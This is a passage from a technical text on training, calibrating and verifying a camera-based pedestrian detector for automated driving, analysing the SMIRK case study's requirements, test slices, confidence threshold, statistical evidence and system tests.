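| Augmentation | No details given | Each alteration, its effect alone and in combination |
| Stopping | After 10 passes through the data | The stopping rule, validation results over time for each group |
| Selection | Average precision at an IoU of 0.5 | All candidates, their random seeds and their scores |
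| Confidence threshold | 0.448 | The costs or limit behind it, the data used to set it |

### Architecture and starting weights

Paterson and colleagues choose a YOLO detector because others have used it successfully for driving, so its weaknesses are fairly well known. Borg and colleagues compared published speeds and accuracies and chose YOLOv5s, a small version, as the best balance of the two. SMIRK has 100 milliseconds to process each image, and the slowest image in its system tests took 51.6 milliseconds. A larger, more accurate version might therefore have met the limit, and timing the larger versions would show whether any do.

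The available computing time also limits redundancy. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) suggests ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks, and recurrent networks, which use earlier video frames as well as the current one. SMIRK's detector has a median time of 22 milliseconds, so an ensemble of five run one after another would take about 110 milliseconds and exceed the limit.

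Starting from a trained network saves computing time. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the team reuses weights from an autonomous truck because the driving scenes are similar. To check that argument, the team could train another network from scratch and compare the two on each group of signs.

Large vision models pretrained on general images can bring a bigger gain. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned such a model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It classified 86.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 75.9% for a smaller network trained on ImageNet alone. The larger model was pretrained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of some 300 million images that outsiders can't inspect.

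Not knowing what data a pretrained model was trained on weakens several parts of a safety argument. The model may already have learned from public driving images such as KITTI, so a good score on them proves little, and the team needs unpublished images for verification. The team also can't check the original images for relevance, wrong labels or sabotage. An anomaly detector fitted to the team's own images, as in SMIRK, will describe only the fine-tuning data. If two supposedly independent detectors come from the same pretrained model, they may well miss the same pedestrian.

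### What the loss function rewards

A common loss for classification is cross-entropy. If the network gives a pedestrian the probability p, the loss is −log p. At p = 0.5 that is 0.69, whether the person is stepping off the kerb ten metres ahead or standing behind a fence 80 metres away. Abrecht and colleagues point out that the training data reflect how often something happens, but a standard loss contains nothing about how severe the consequences are. Developers can add severity by giving each example a weight w:

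(1/n) · [w₁ · L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + wₙ · L(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

Showing the network severe cases more often has a similar effect.

Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, weighted pedestrians by the danger they were in. They started from the focal loss,

−α · (1 − p)^γ · log p,

which plays down objects that the network already recognises. Here α is a constant and γ is 2. They replaced the exponent γ with γ − κ, where κ runs from 0 for a pedestrian in no danger to 1 for one in the greatest danger. Two-thirds of κ depends on the earliest time at which the car and the pedestrian could collide, allowing for every way the pedestrian might move. The other third depends on distance, because a slow car can have a long time to collision with someone standing right in front of it.

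The loss was tested on nuScenes with two detectors, FCOS and RetinaNet. The test images contained 159 critical pedestrians, who were within 20 metres and less than 1.7 seconds from a possible collision. Recall for this group rose from 91.8% to 95.0% with FCOS and from 88.1% to 90.6% with RetinaNet. Average precision for all pedestrians fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

FCOS found five more people and RetinaNet four, so chance could explain much of the gain. Lowering γ to 1 for everybody, a cruder change, gave RetinaNet three of its four extra detections but cut FCOS's recall to 83.0%. Lyssenko and colleagues also left false positives unweighted. Only about 32% of FCOS's boxes were correct in these tests, so a car could not brake for every box.

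The formula multiplies the original loss by 1/(1 − p)^κ, which oddly gives the smallest relative increase to the pedestrians the network is closest to missing. With κ = 1, a pedestrian's loss becomes ten times as large if the network's score p is 0.9, but only 11% larger if p is 0.1. The loss at 0.1 is still much larger in absolute terms. A constant multiplier would raise both losses by the same factor.

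Weighting also changes what the scores mean. Suppose that one in ten blurred shapes of a certain kind is a pedestrian, and the loss counts every pedestrian nine times. The network then learns the p that minimises

−[9 · 0.1 · log p + 0.9 · log(1 − p)],

which is 0.5, not 0.1. A team that builds the cost of a miss into the loss and then lowers the confidence threshold for the same reason has counted it twice.

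Weights can also apply to parts of an object. A car that overestimates the distance to a truck may brake too late. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes IoU so that the near side of the true box counts for more. Each point's weight is the ratio of the distance to the box's centre to the distance to that point, raised to a power. With a power of 4, the near end of a four-metre car centred ten metres ahead has about five times the weight of the far end.

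Adding this measure to the loss of SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model that still outputs boxes, reduced its collision rate from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. Its standard detection score also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a team choosing by that score would have rejected the version with the lower collision rate. The test compares planned paths with recorded traffic, which cannot react to the car, so the figures do not predict collision rates on the road. Fine-tuning two ordinary detectors with the new loss improved both the standard score and a safety-oriented one.

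### Augmentation and adversarial training

Developers make their training data more varied by cropping, rotating or flipping recorded images, or by adding noise. They assume that each change leaves the label correct. Flipping is harmless for pedestrians, but it turns a "keep left" sign into a "keep right" sign. Flipping German images would also move stop signs to the left of the road, where most of them stand in Britain, but would reverse their lettering.

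Paterson and colleagues use mix-up, which blends two images and their labels, and require evidence that a new combination of techniques works as well as expected. Testers need to know which alterations the developers used, because if a network was trained on artificial fog, good results on more artificial fog are weak evidence of how it performs in real fog. The same is true of synthetic rain.

In adversarial training, developers add images manipulated to fool the network to its training data. Sämann and colleagues cite reports that this makes networks more robust, depending on the number of such images and how they are generated. Abrecht and colleagues warn that adversarial training can reduce performance on ordinary images and robustness to some other kinds of image corruption.

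Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose it lowers recall on ordinary images from 97% to 95% but raises recall from 10% to 60% when an adversarial patch is present. If a share q of encounters involves a patch, overall recall gains 50q percentage points from those encounters and loses 2(1 − q) from the rest. The gain and loss are equal at q = 2/52, or one encounter in 26. Patches on real roads are surely far rarer, so the network would miss more people overall than it did before adversarial training. An attacker can choose a place where a miss does the most harm, which strengthens the case for some protection. However, combining the camera with another sensor may provide that protection without lowering recall on ordinary images.

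### Stopping and choosing a candidate

As training continues, the loss on the training images keeps falling, but the loss on validation images eventually levels off or rises because the network starts to memorise the training images. Lyssenko and colleagues stopped when the validation loss levelled off, after about four passes through the data. Borg and colleagues stopped after ten passes and give no reason. Since their validation images show no new pedestrian figures, they could hardly have detected memorisation from the validation loss.

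Even with better validation data, the average loss can fall while results for wheelchair users get worse. Plotting each group's results over time would reveal this before the team decides when to stop training.

YOLOv5 normally ranks networks by combining average precision at ten IoU thresholds. Borg and colleagues used only the 0.5 threshold because a simple measure is easier to explain in a safety argument. However, this measure is hardly informative at SMIRK's level of performance. On the internal test data, the detector had an average precision of over 0.99 for pedestrians within 80 metres, yet it produced four times as many false positives as the requirements allow.

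A measure that correlates more strongly with collision rates can help with the choice. In earlier simulations, Liao and colleagues compared detection scores with the collision rates of the vehicles that used the detectors. Mean average precision had an absolute correlation of 0.70 with the collision rate. The absolute correlation was 0.93 for a score that also rewards boxes for covering the whole object and not placing it too far away.

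If several candidates meet all the requirements, Paterson and colleagues plot their misses against their false positives and choose one that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other candidate does better on one without doing worse on the other. More than one candidate can be Pareto optimal, and the choice between them depends on what the car encounters. Suppose detector A misses stop signs in 3% of frames and reports false ones in 0.8%, while B has rates of 4% and 0.3%. Both satisfy SR1 and SR2. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false detection and half of all frames contain a stop sign, A is better. If only one frame in 100 contains a sign, B is better, with about 40% less expected harm. The log should therefore state the assumed proportion of frames that contain a sign, as well as the assumed harm of each error.

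### Equal scores, different failures

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. To look for this, they trained the smaller ImageNet network 50 times, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the initial weights and the order of the images. They also fine-tuned the large pretrained model 30 times. Within each group, accuracy varied by only about 0.1 percentage points.

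They then gave the networks stress tests, such as images with added noise or blur, and networks that had been practically indistinguishable performed differently. The researchers found the same pattern in medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. In a simpler experiment, they built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic data. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy on British people and its accuracy on other people was 0.135, so accuracy on one group barely predicted accuracy on the other.

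D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test. To apply them to a pedestrian detector, a team could score the detector separately on each group of people, test it on images from a different camera, and change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of a jacket, to see whether the detector then misses the person.

These tests are worth running on several networks that differ only in their seed. If ten out of ten pass, for example, the data and loss probably enforce the behaviour. If only six pass, training meets the requirement by luck. The team can still release one of the six after testing it on fresh images, but the next retraining may produce a network that fails. SMIRK's log describes a single training run, so readers can't tell whether a network trained with another seed would have confused as many cones with pedestrians.

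### Where to set the confidence threshold

Let p be the probability that a pedestrian is in the car's path, C_miss the cost of failing to brake for one and C_ghost the cost of braking for nothing. The expected cost of braking is (1 − p) · C_ghost, and the expected cost of not braking is p · C_miss. The car should therefore brake when

p > C_ghost / (C_ghost + C_miss).

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The car should brake at that score even though there is a 90% chance that nobody is there. The estimates of harm have to account for what usually happens next, including whether the driver could still brake and whether another car is close behind.

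Borg and colleagues set the threshold at 0.448, where the detector produced 0.1% false positives per image on the validation data, the limit in SMIRK's requirements. They did not estimate the harm from each kind of error. If the scores were true probabilities, this threshold would imply that a miss is only 1.2 times as harmful as ghost braking. This ratio is more reasonable than it may seem, because the team had judged that drivers can usually compensate for a missed pedestrian but can't counteract ghost braking. Still, nobody chose the ratio, which is a by-product of the false-positive limit.

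A limit on false positives doesn't require calibrated scores or a price on injuries, but the result depends on the images. With the threshold at 0.448, the detector alone produced 0.42% false positives per image on the internal test data and 0.21% on the verification data, for objects within 80 metres. Most of the false positives in the internal test were cones and spheres, which the development data did not include.

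The validation data were probably a weak test for such objects. If cylinders were as rare there as in the development data as a whole (0.23% of images), the detector could have mistaken four cylinders in ten for pedestrians and still met the 0.1% limit. SMIRK met the limit in both later tests only with its anomaly detector.

### Why a score is not a probability

The cost rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 10% of boxes with a score near 0.1 are correct. If only 3% of those boxes were correct, the expected cost of braking would be more than three times that of not braking.

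Many classifiers calculate their scores with the softmax function. From raw outputs z₁ to zₖ, one for each class, it gives class i the score

e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₖ)).

Softmax scores add up to 1 over the classes the designers listed. If the classes are pedestrian, cyclist and car, the three scores for a deer still add up to 100%. Large raw outputs also produce extreme scores. With two classes, outputs of 2 and 0 give the first class 88%, while outputs of 10 and 0 give it more than 99.99%. Willers and colleagues report that networks of this kind tend to be overconfident, and that common designs can produce arbitrarily high scores for inputs far from the training data. SMIRK's detector uses a sigmoid function, which scores each class separately, but a large raw output still gives a score close to 1.

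A single score also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the data, for example when a distant pedestrian is a blur 20 pixels high. More training images would not reduce it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the network has not learned, for example when the training data contains very few wheelchairs, and more images of them would reduce it. Abrecht and colleagues explain that a single network can learn to report aleatoric uncertainty if developers give it a suitable loss. Estimating epistemic uncertainty takes additional information, which developers can get by comparing several networks, or by running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, and treating disagreement as a warning. These estimates can also be wrong, so a monitor that relies on them in the car needs its own tests.

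To measure calibration, testers sort boxes into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of boxes that are correct. Suppose 600 boxes have an average score of 0.95 and 90% are correct, while 400 have an average score of 0.60 and 50% are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by the number of boxes, which here is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. If a car brakes for any box that scores at least 0.1, the gap near 0.1 matters more than this average. The measure also leaves out pedestrians for whom the network outputs no box, so a well-calibrated detector can still miss many people.

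Temperature scaling is a simple way to calibrate the scores, and Sämann and colleagues describe it as effective. Developers divide all raw outputs by one number, T, which they fit on images not used to train the network. With T = 1.5, a sigmoid score of 0.95 drops to 0.88. The order of the boxes stays the same, so for a detector with one class, temperature scaling amounts to moving the threshold. At the same T, a calibrated threshold of 0.1 corresponds to an uncalibrated score of about 0.04.

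Calibration holds only for a particular mix of situations. SMIRK's development data contain about 49 images with a pedestrian for every one without. Suppose the detector were perfectly calibrated on those images and then used where the radar picked up as many other objects as pedestrians. A score of 0.9, which meant odds of 9 to 1 in the development data, would now mean odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%. This assumes that the pedestrians and other objects look the same as before and only their proportions change. If their appearance changes too, there is no simple correction. Abrecht and colleagues note that calibration gets worse on data unlike the training data, which is where a reliable score would be most useful.

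### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee without requiring calibrated scores. Suppose a team wants to know how far to enlarge its predicted boxes so that they contain the whole pedestrian. It takes 999 pedestrians held out from training and measures how many pixels each predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the true box. It then takes the 950th smallest of these margins, which might be 12 pixels. For n pedestrians and an accepted error rate α, here 5%, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

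The guarantee requires the next pedestrian to be exchangeable with the other 999, which means that every order of the 1,000 pedestrians is equally likely. The margin this pedestrian needs is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the probability that 12 pixels are enough is at least 95%. A poorer network would need a larger margin for the same guarantee.

When the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box to enlarge. If the team leaves missed pedestrians out, the guarantee covers only the people the detector finds. If the team includes them, each one needs an infinite margin, so no finite margin can give 95% coverage when the detector misses 7% of pedestrians.

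A related method, conformal risk control, sets the confidence threshold instead. The team chooses the highest threshold at which the detector misses no more than 49 of the 999 pedestrians. The probability of missing the next one is then at most (49 + 1)/1,000, or 5%. The method does not limit the number of false positives at that threshold.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for driving. 999 video frames of ten people provide little more information than ten examples. A new camera, another city or the first snow can also break the assumption, and the calculation cannot detect this.

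The guarantee is also an average over all pedestrians, so it can hold even if the detector often misses people in one group. The team can calibrate each group separately, but each group then needs at least 19 examples for a 95% guarantee and at least 999 for a 99.9% guarantee. The labels must also identify the groups.

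## Evaluation by testing

By the time developers have frozen the network's weights and set the confidence threshold, they have seen results on the development and internal test data many times. Evaluation therefore starts again with data they have never used. It determines whether the network meets each requirement, where it performs worst, and whether the vehicle behaves safely with the network installed.

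### The order of work

Under ISO/PAS 8800, as Hawkins explains, testers begin with the components that can run alone, continue with the integrated AI system and finish with the vehicle. Combined with AMLAS, this gives the following order:

1. People who did not develop the network collect the verification data and keep them away from the developers.
2. The testers write at least one test for each requirement, with a pass/fail criterion. They also choose the slices, which are subsets of the test data that share a property, such as images of children.
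3. They run the frozen network on the verification data and report a result for every requirement and slice.
4. They repeat these tests on the computer that the vehicle will use.
5. They connect the network to the rest of the software and then to the vehicle, and test the vehicle against its own safety requirements.

Testers have to set the criteria and slices before they see the first results, because once they know the scores, they can easily find a criterion that the network meets.

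Engineers from the company Infotiv led the verification of SMIRK and took no part in developing the detector. The company Semcon had led development with support from RISE. The separation was less strict for the system tests, as Borg and colleagues report that the first three authors, who work for RISE and Semcon, decided that two of the requirement tests had passed.

### SMIRK's detector against its requirements

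The verification data contain 208,884 images, 97% of which show a pedestrian. The table gives the results for the detector without the anomaly detector that checks its detections in the complete system.

| Requirement | Limit | Result | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 151,976 / 158,066 |
| 2. Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 165 / 92,592 |
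| 3. False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 330 / 158,066 |

The detector alone fails the third requirement, and SMIRK meets it only with the anomaly detector switched on.

The published 96.1% is the number of correct detections divided by the number of all images within 80 metres, including 5,880 that show no pedestrian. Recall, which excludes those images, is 99.86%. A perfect detector would have scored only 96.3% on the published measure, and it would have failed if more than 7% of the images had shown no pedestrian.

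Images of pedestrians also affect the false-positive rate, but they make it look better. Borg and colleagues attribute the 330 false positives to pyramids and children in roughly equal shares, but their results for each slice support this only for all distances together. Within 80 metres, only 24 false positives are on images of pedestrians. The other 306 are on the 5,880 images without a pedestrian, or 5.2% of them. The published rate is much lower because SMIRK's scenes contain at most one object, so an image of a pedestrian has almost nothing else in it to mistake for one. If half the objects that the radar picked up were shapes like those in the images without a pedestrian, the detector would have a false-positive rate of about 2.6% per image, 26 times the limit.

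### When a false positive is a person

A false positive in an image does not necessarily cause needless braking. Of the detector's 990 false positives over all distances, 534 were boxes around real people that overlapped the true box too little. In 512 of these, the person was the child, nearly always more than 80 metres away, where a small figure covers so few pixels that good overlap is hard to achieve.

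The counts suggest that a badly placed box counted as both a false positive and a miss. The written definition of a miss is a pedestrian with no predicted box at all, but correct detections and misses add up to exactly 202,712, the number of images with a pedestrian.

A false positive in an image may have no effect on the car. SMIRK uses its camera only after a radar warning, so a bush that the detector mistakes for a person does not matter if it stands well clear of the road. A correct detection can still lead to a system error if it comes too late. Borg and colleagues therefore use "false positive" only for images and "ghost braking" for the car, and they recommend teaching project staff the difference.

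### Slices

The following table shows the detector's results for each slice, again without the anomaly detector. Rows that don't list a distance cover all distances.

| Slice | Images | Misses | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 208,884 | 4,255 | 0.979 |
| Closer than 50 m | 92,028 | 165 | 0.998 |
| 50 to 80 m | 65,330 | 45 | 0.999 |
| Running (at least 3 m/s) | 58,267 | 716 | 0.987 |
| Walking | 149,617 | 3,538 | 0.976 |
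| Partly hidden | 1,031 | 165 | 0.840 |
| Man | 69,292 | 54 | 0.999 |
| Woman | 69,291 | 74 | 0.999 |
| Child | 69,301 | 4,126 | 0.939 |

The detector does worse than its 0.98 average on two groups. The child accounts for 97% of all misses, but nearly all of these are more than 80 metres away, where no requirement applies. More worryingly, the detector misses 16% of partly hidden pedestrians, meaning those whose box touches the edge of the image, as when someone enters the camera's view.

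This slice has 165 misses and 22 false positives, the same as the slice closer than 50 metres, so almost certainly every miss at close range was a person at the edge of the image. Such a person may be in serious danger, because when a car and a pedestrian on a collision course both keep a constant speed and direction, the pedestrian stays at the same angle from the car. For a car travelling at 36 km/h and someone running across the road at 4 m/s, that angle is about 22 degrees. SMIRK's camera sees 22.5 degrees to each side, so the runner would stay at the edge of the image until the collision. If the car were going slower than about 35 km/h, the runner would be outside the image, and no score for the detector would reflect this.

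The requirements on the whole data set hardly constrain this slice. If the detector had missed all 1,031 partly hidden pedestrians, the miss rate within 50 metres would have been 1.1%, still far below the 7% limit. The detector would have failed if the same limit had applied to the slice alone. Borg and colleagues conclude that all requirements are met and record the weakness in a log of erroneous behaviour, which engineers could use to design a response elsewhere in the vehicle. Whether a person who is half outside the image counts as "captured in the field of view", the wording used in the robustness requirements, should be settled before testing.

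The slices by age and sex are less informative than their size suggests. Each contains only one pedestrian figure from the simulator's catalogue, so a recall of 0.999 for "woman" means the detector nearly always finds one particular woman in business clothes. No slice covers pedestrians who stand still, and none combines properties, such as a running child at the edge of the image.

### How many encounters a claim needs

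Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The probability of no miss in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

After 300 encounters without a miss, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. If one miss occurs, the upper bound on the miss rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of encounters, and the same claim requires about 47,000 encounters. The team can't leave the miss out of the count. If it corrects the network, it can't keep the earlier successes either, because they belong to a different network.

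An encounter is one meeting with a pedestrian, however many frames the camera records. SMIRK's verification images show three human figures in 1,848 runs, averaging 110 images each. The table shows what the team could have claimed if the detector had made no errors, depending on what the team treats as independent.

| Independent unit | Number | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
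| Images with a pedestrian | 202,712 | 1 in 68,000 |
| Runs | 1,848 | 1 in 617 |
| Human figures | 3 | 63% |

The bottom row uses the exact formula because 3/n is a poor approximation for small n. This row applies to a claim about new people. If the detector couldn't recognise 63% of all possible figures, there would still be a 5% chance of drawing three that it could.

Images from the same run are neither fully independent nor exact copies. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two images from the same run and m is the number of images per run, the effective sample size is

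n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ).

With m = 110 and ρ = 0.5, the 202,712 images carry about as much information as 3,700 independent ones. Even this figure is too high for SMIRK, because its runs follow a fixed grid of settings rather than a random sample. The results apply only to that grid and can't be converted into a failure rate in traffic.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) shows how other evidence can reduce the testing needed. It uses the probability of failure per demand, where a demand might be an image to classify. A team first states how confident it is, based on how it built and checked the network, that this probability is below some value. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution of failure probabilities that fits this statement, and updates it with the test results.

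Suppose a team is 90% confident before testing that its detector fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 with 90% probability and just above 1 in 10,000 with 10% probability. After n encounters without a failure, the odds in favour of the lower rate grow from 9 to about 9 · e^(0.00009n). They reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 8,300 encounters instead of 30,000. This reduction depends entirely on the initial 90%, which is hard to justify for a network whose failures nobody can predict from its weights.

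The open challenges listed by Zhao and colleagues include the assumptions that demands are independent and that conditions of use do not change. They report a belief that dependence between demands has a negligible effect when failures are very rare, but call for more research. This belief may be reasonable for separate encounters, but not for neighbouring video frames.

### Rare cases

If 0.5% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, a random sample of 30,000 pedestrian encounters includes about 150 wheelchair users. With no misses among them, the upper bound on the miss rate for this group is 2%, 200 times the bound for pedestrians as a whole. A team would need six million encounters from ordinary traffic to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 for wheelchair users.

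Staged tests and deliberately enriched data reduce the effort. If the network misses no one in 300 independent staged encounters with wheelchair users, the upper bound on its miss rate for that group is 1%. Wheelchair users make up 0.5% of pedestrians, so they add at most 0.005 percentage points to the overall miss rate, or half of a 1 in 10,000 budget. A few hundred encounters can therefore put an upper limit on a rare group's contribution to the overall miss rate, but they can't show that the group is as safe as everyone else, which needs its own target.

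Testers also need to choose which rare cases to stage. Paterson and colleagues add images at the extremes of each condition and ask experts which combinations are hard for human drivers or caused trouble for earlier automated vehicles. Abrecht and colleagues point out that not every rare case is difficult, even if the network has never seen it, and that some cases, such as a mostly hidden pedestrian, may be impossible for a single sensor. Testing those cases is still useful, because consistent failure shows that the vehicle needs another sensor or a lower speed.

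A team cannot stage a case that nobody has thought of, but it can estimate how often such cases occur. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next object will be of a new kind by taking a random sample of encounters and dividing the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the total number of encounters. If 60 kinds of object appear only once in 30,000 encounters, the next encounter has about a 1 in 500 chance of involving a new kind. The figure depends on how finely the team divides objects into kinds, and it does not predict how the detector will respond to new kinds of object.

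### Weighting errors by danger

Slices divide the test data by groups of people, but within a slice, missing a pedestrian ten metres ahead still counts the same as missing one on a distant pavement. Safety-aware metrics weight each error by distance, by whether the object is on a collision course, or by how the error changes the car's plan.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, convert errors into braking. If a car is closing on an object at a relative speed Δv, the object is at distance R and the system takes t seconds to react, the car has to brake at

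a = Δv² / (2 · (R − Δv · t)).

A car with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary pedestrian. If it detects the pedestrian at 50 metres, it has to brake at about 2 m/s², which is gentle. At 15 metres, it has to brake at about 9 m/s², close to the physical limit of about 10 m/s². For a missed object, the metric is the highest deceleration required while the miss lasts, with an allowance for the object's own acceleration. For a phantom object, it is the average required deceleration multiplied by the phantom's duration, which gives the speed the car would lose by braking unnecessarily.

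The researchers applied this to three combinations of detector and tracker. These are the results for cars in nuScenes, with each object counted once however many frames the error lasts:

| System | Missed cars | Sum of peak braking (m/s²) | Phantom cars | Sum of lost speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 7,550 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 8,247 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
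| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 9,766 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

AB3DMOT produces fewer phantoms than CenterPoint, but they last longer and would cause a 50% greater loss of speed. BEVFusion has by far the fewest phantoms but also the most misses. All three ran at the same score threshold, but their scores are calibrated differently, so a different threshold could change the ranking.

Across two data sets, 65% to 93% of the errors were below the level that Kaul and colleagues consider critical. Many of the rest may be harmless too. The metric first checks whether a collision is physically possible, but this check does not account for lanes. About 90% of the "critical" missed cars were outside the car's path, half of them more than 20 metres to the side. With a stricter check that assumes one predicted path for each vehicle, the number of critical misses fell from 2,946 to 47, but this check can fail to flag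 a car that is about to turn. Because the count depends so heavily on the choice of check, the metric is suitable for finding errors worth examining, as its developers recommend, but not for certifying a detector.

Liao and colleagues score the position of each box instead. Their measure multiplies two factors. One is the share of the true object that the predicted box covers in the image. The other compares distances at three points on the side of the object facing the car:

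(r₁ · r₂ · r₃)^(1/3), where r = min(1, true distance / predicted distance).

The published formula has a maximum in place of the minimum used here, but the accompanying description fits only a minimum. A box that covers 90% of a truck and places it 10% too far away scores 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.82. A box that is too large and 10% too near scores 1, because the error would only make the car brake early. The final score averages this measure with an ordinary detection score to penalise false detections and missed objects as well. This combined score tracked simulated collision rates more closely than mean average precision did.

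Weighting a metric for safety can change how much a design appears to help. In one test, Liao and colleagues added roadside lidar to a car's own lidar at an intersection. Mean average precision for objects visible from the car rose from 57.0% to 67.5%. When they matched boxes with a measure that gives more weight to the near side of each object, the score rose only from 55.1% to 55.8%. The combined system found more objects but tended to place them slightly too far from the car.

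A third approach compares the car's plans. Kaul and colleagues cite a metric by Philion and colleagues that measures how far the planned path changes when the planner receives the detector's output instead of the true objects. If p is the probability that the planner gives a path with the true objects and q the probability with the detected ones, the difference is

Σ p · log(p/q), summed over the possible paths.

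If a detector misses a parked car that does not affect the plan, p and q are equal and the error scores zero. If the miss reduces the probability of braking from 90% to 20%, the score is about 1.15. This approach is weak because it reproduces the planner's mistakes. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so a metric based on it might have given a low score to the failure to recognise one there.

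Pedestrians are harder to weight by criticality than cars because they can turn or stop within a step. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore bases its metric on the uncertainty in how pedestrians and other vulnerable road users move. *EPSM* (2025) adds lane detection, since a lane detection error can change which objects are critical. Unweighted counts are still needed because every weighting depends on assumptions about motion that may be wrong in the cases that end in a collision.

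### On the vehicle's own computer

Developers usually train and test networks on powerful machines, but the vehicle has a smaller computer with limits on power and heat. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to identify the differences between the two environments and evaluate their effect on the safety requirements.

One common difference between the trained network and the deployed one is the precision of the weights. Training software normally stores each weight as a 32-bit number. To save memory and time, engineers often convert the weights to 8 bits, which allow only 256 values. If the weights in a layer range from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are then about 0.008 apart, and a weight of 0.003 becomes zero. SMIRK's network file is about 14 megabytes for 7.5 million parameters, or roughly 16 bits each, so it already seems to use reduced precision.

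Each rounding error is tiny, but together they shift the detector's scores, and a pedestrian's score that was just above the confidence threshold can drop below it. Overall recall may barely change when this happens. Suppose the original network misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, and the 8-bit version finds 40 of those but misses 45 others. Recall falls by only 0.05 percentage points, yet the 45 new misses may all be people in dark clothing at dusk. Testers should run both versions on the same images, inspect every pedestrian whose result changed, and repeat the tests on each slice. They may also have to reset the confidence threshold.

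Abrecht and colleagues note that a late detection can have the same effect as a missed one, so timing needs its own tests. The slowest time matters more than the average, and testers should measure it while the computer is hot and running all its other tasks. SMIRK's processing times come from a simulation, not a vehicle's computer. It is written in Python, which Borg and colleagues would replace with another language in a real car, so testers would have to repeat the timing tests.

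### Testing the whole system

The team tested the complete SMIRK system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations by pairwise selection, and in 13 scenarios with a simple shape on a collision course. They then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings.

SMIRK began to brake in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for a shape. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 11 m/s, and the car had slowed to 3.1 m/s when it hit them. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit them at 15.99 m/s.

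Both collisions count as passed tests, because the criterion was that SMIRK starts to brake. A criterion based on harm, such as a maximum impact speed, would have led to an investigation. Something must have delayed or weakened the braking. If the simulated car could brake at 8 m/s², as a modern car can on dry asphalt, immediate full braking would have stopped it after about eight metres in the 11 m/s scenario and reduced the impact speed to about 3.4 m/s in the 16 m/s scenario.

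The published measurements show no delay between the radar's first warning and the brake command, so the detector was probably not the cause. Neither these measurements nor a test of the detector alone would reveal a late radar warning or slow brakes, which is a good reason to test the whole system even when the network's scores are excellent.

The system tests are less independent than the detector tests. Only 12 of the 25 scenarios use the three figures reserved for verification, and four use a man from the development data. The tests are also too few to support a claim about rates. Even if the 26 runs with shapes were independent samples of real traffic, the absence of ghost braking would only show that SMIRK brakes for fewer than about 11% of such objects.

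### What simulation can support

In a simulator, a team can repeat a scene of a child running in front of a car a thousand times, changing one setting at a time and knowing the exact position of every object. Simulation also captures how the car's actions affect what its camera sees next. It is therefore well suited to checking the logic between components, comparing two versions of a system, and finding situations that lead to a collision.

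Search algorithms can help find failures by adjusting speeds, angles and distances step by step towards a collision, instead of running a fixed set of scenarios. Borg and colleagues consider a systematic grid the necessary starting point for a safety argument and search a useful addition. The share of failures in such a search cannot be used to estimate how often they would occur on the road, because the search steers towards them.

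A failure in simulation is worth investigating whenever the situation could occur in reality, but a success is weaker evidence because it may depend on something the simulator leaves out. All of SMIRK's pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all its shapes share a simpler one, so the tests can't show whether the radar would detect a small child later than an adult. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. AMLAS requires separate evidence that the test platform is sufficiently representative of the real one. For a real car, that would mean repeating some of the simulated scenarios on a test track, with dummies in place of people, and comparing the time of detection, the start of braking and the stopping distance.

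## Evaluation beyond test sets: robustness, proof and inspection

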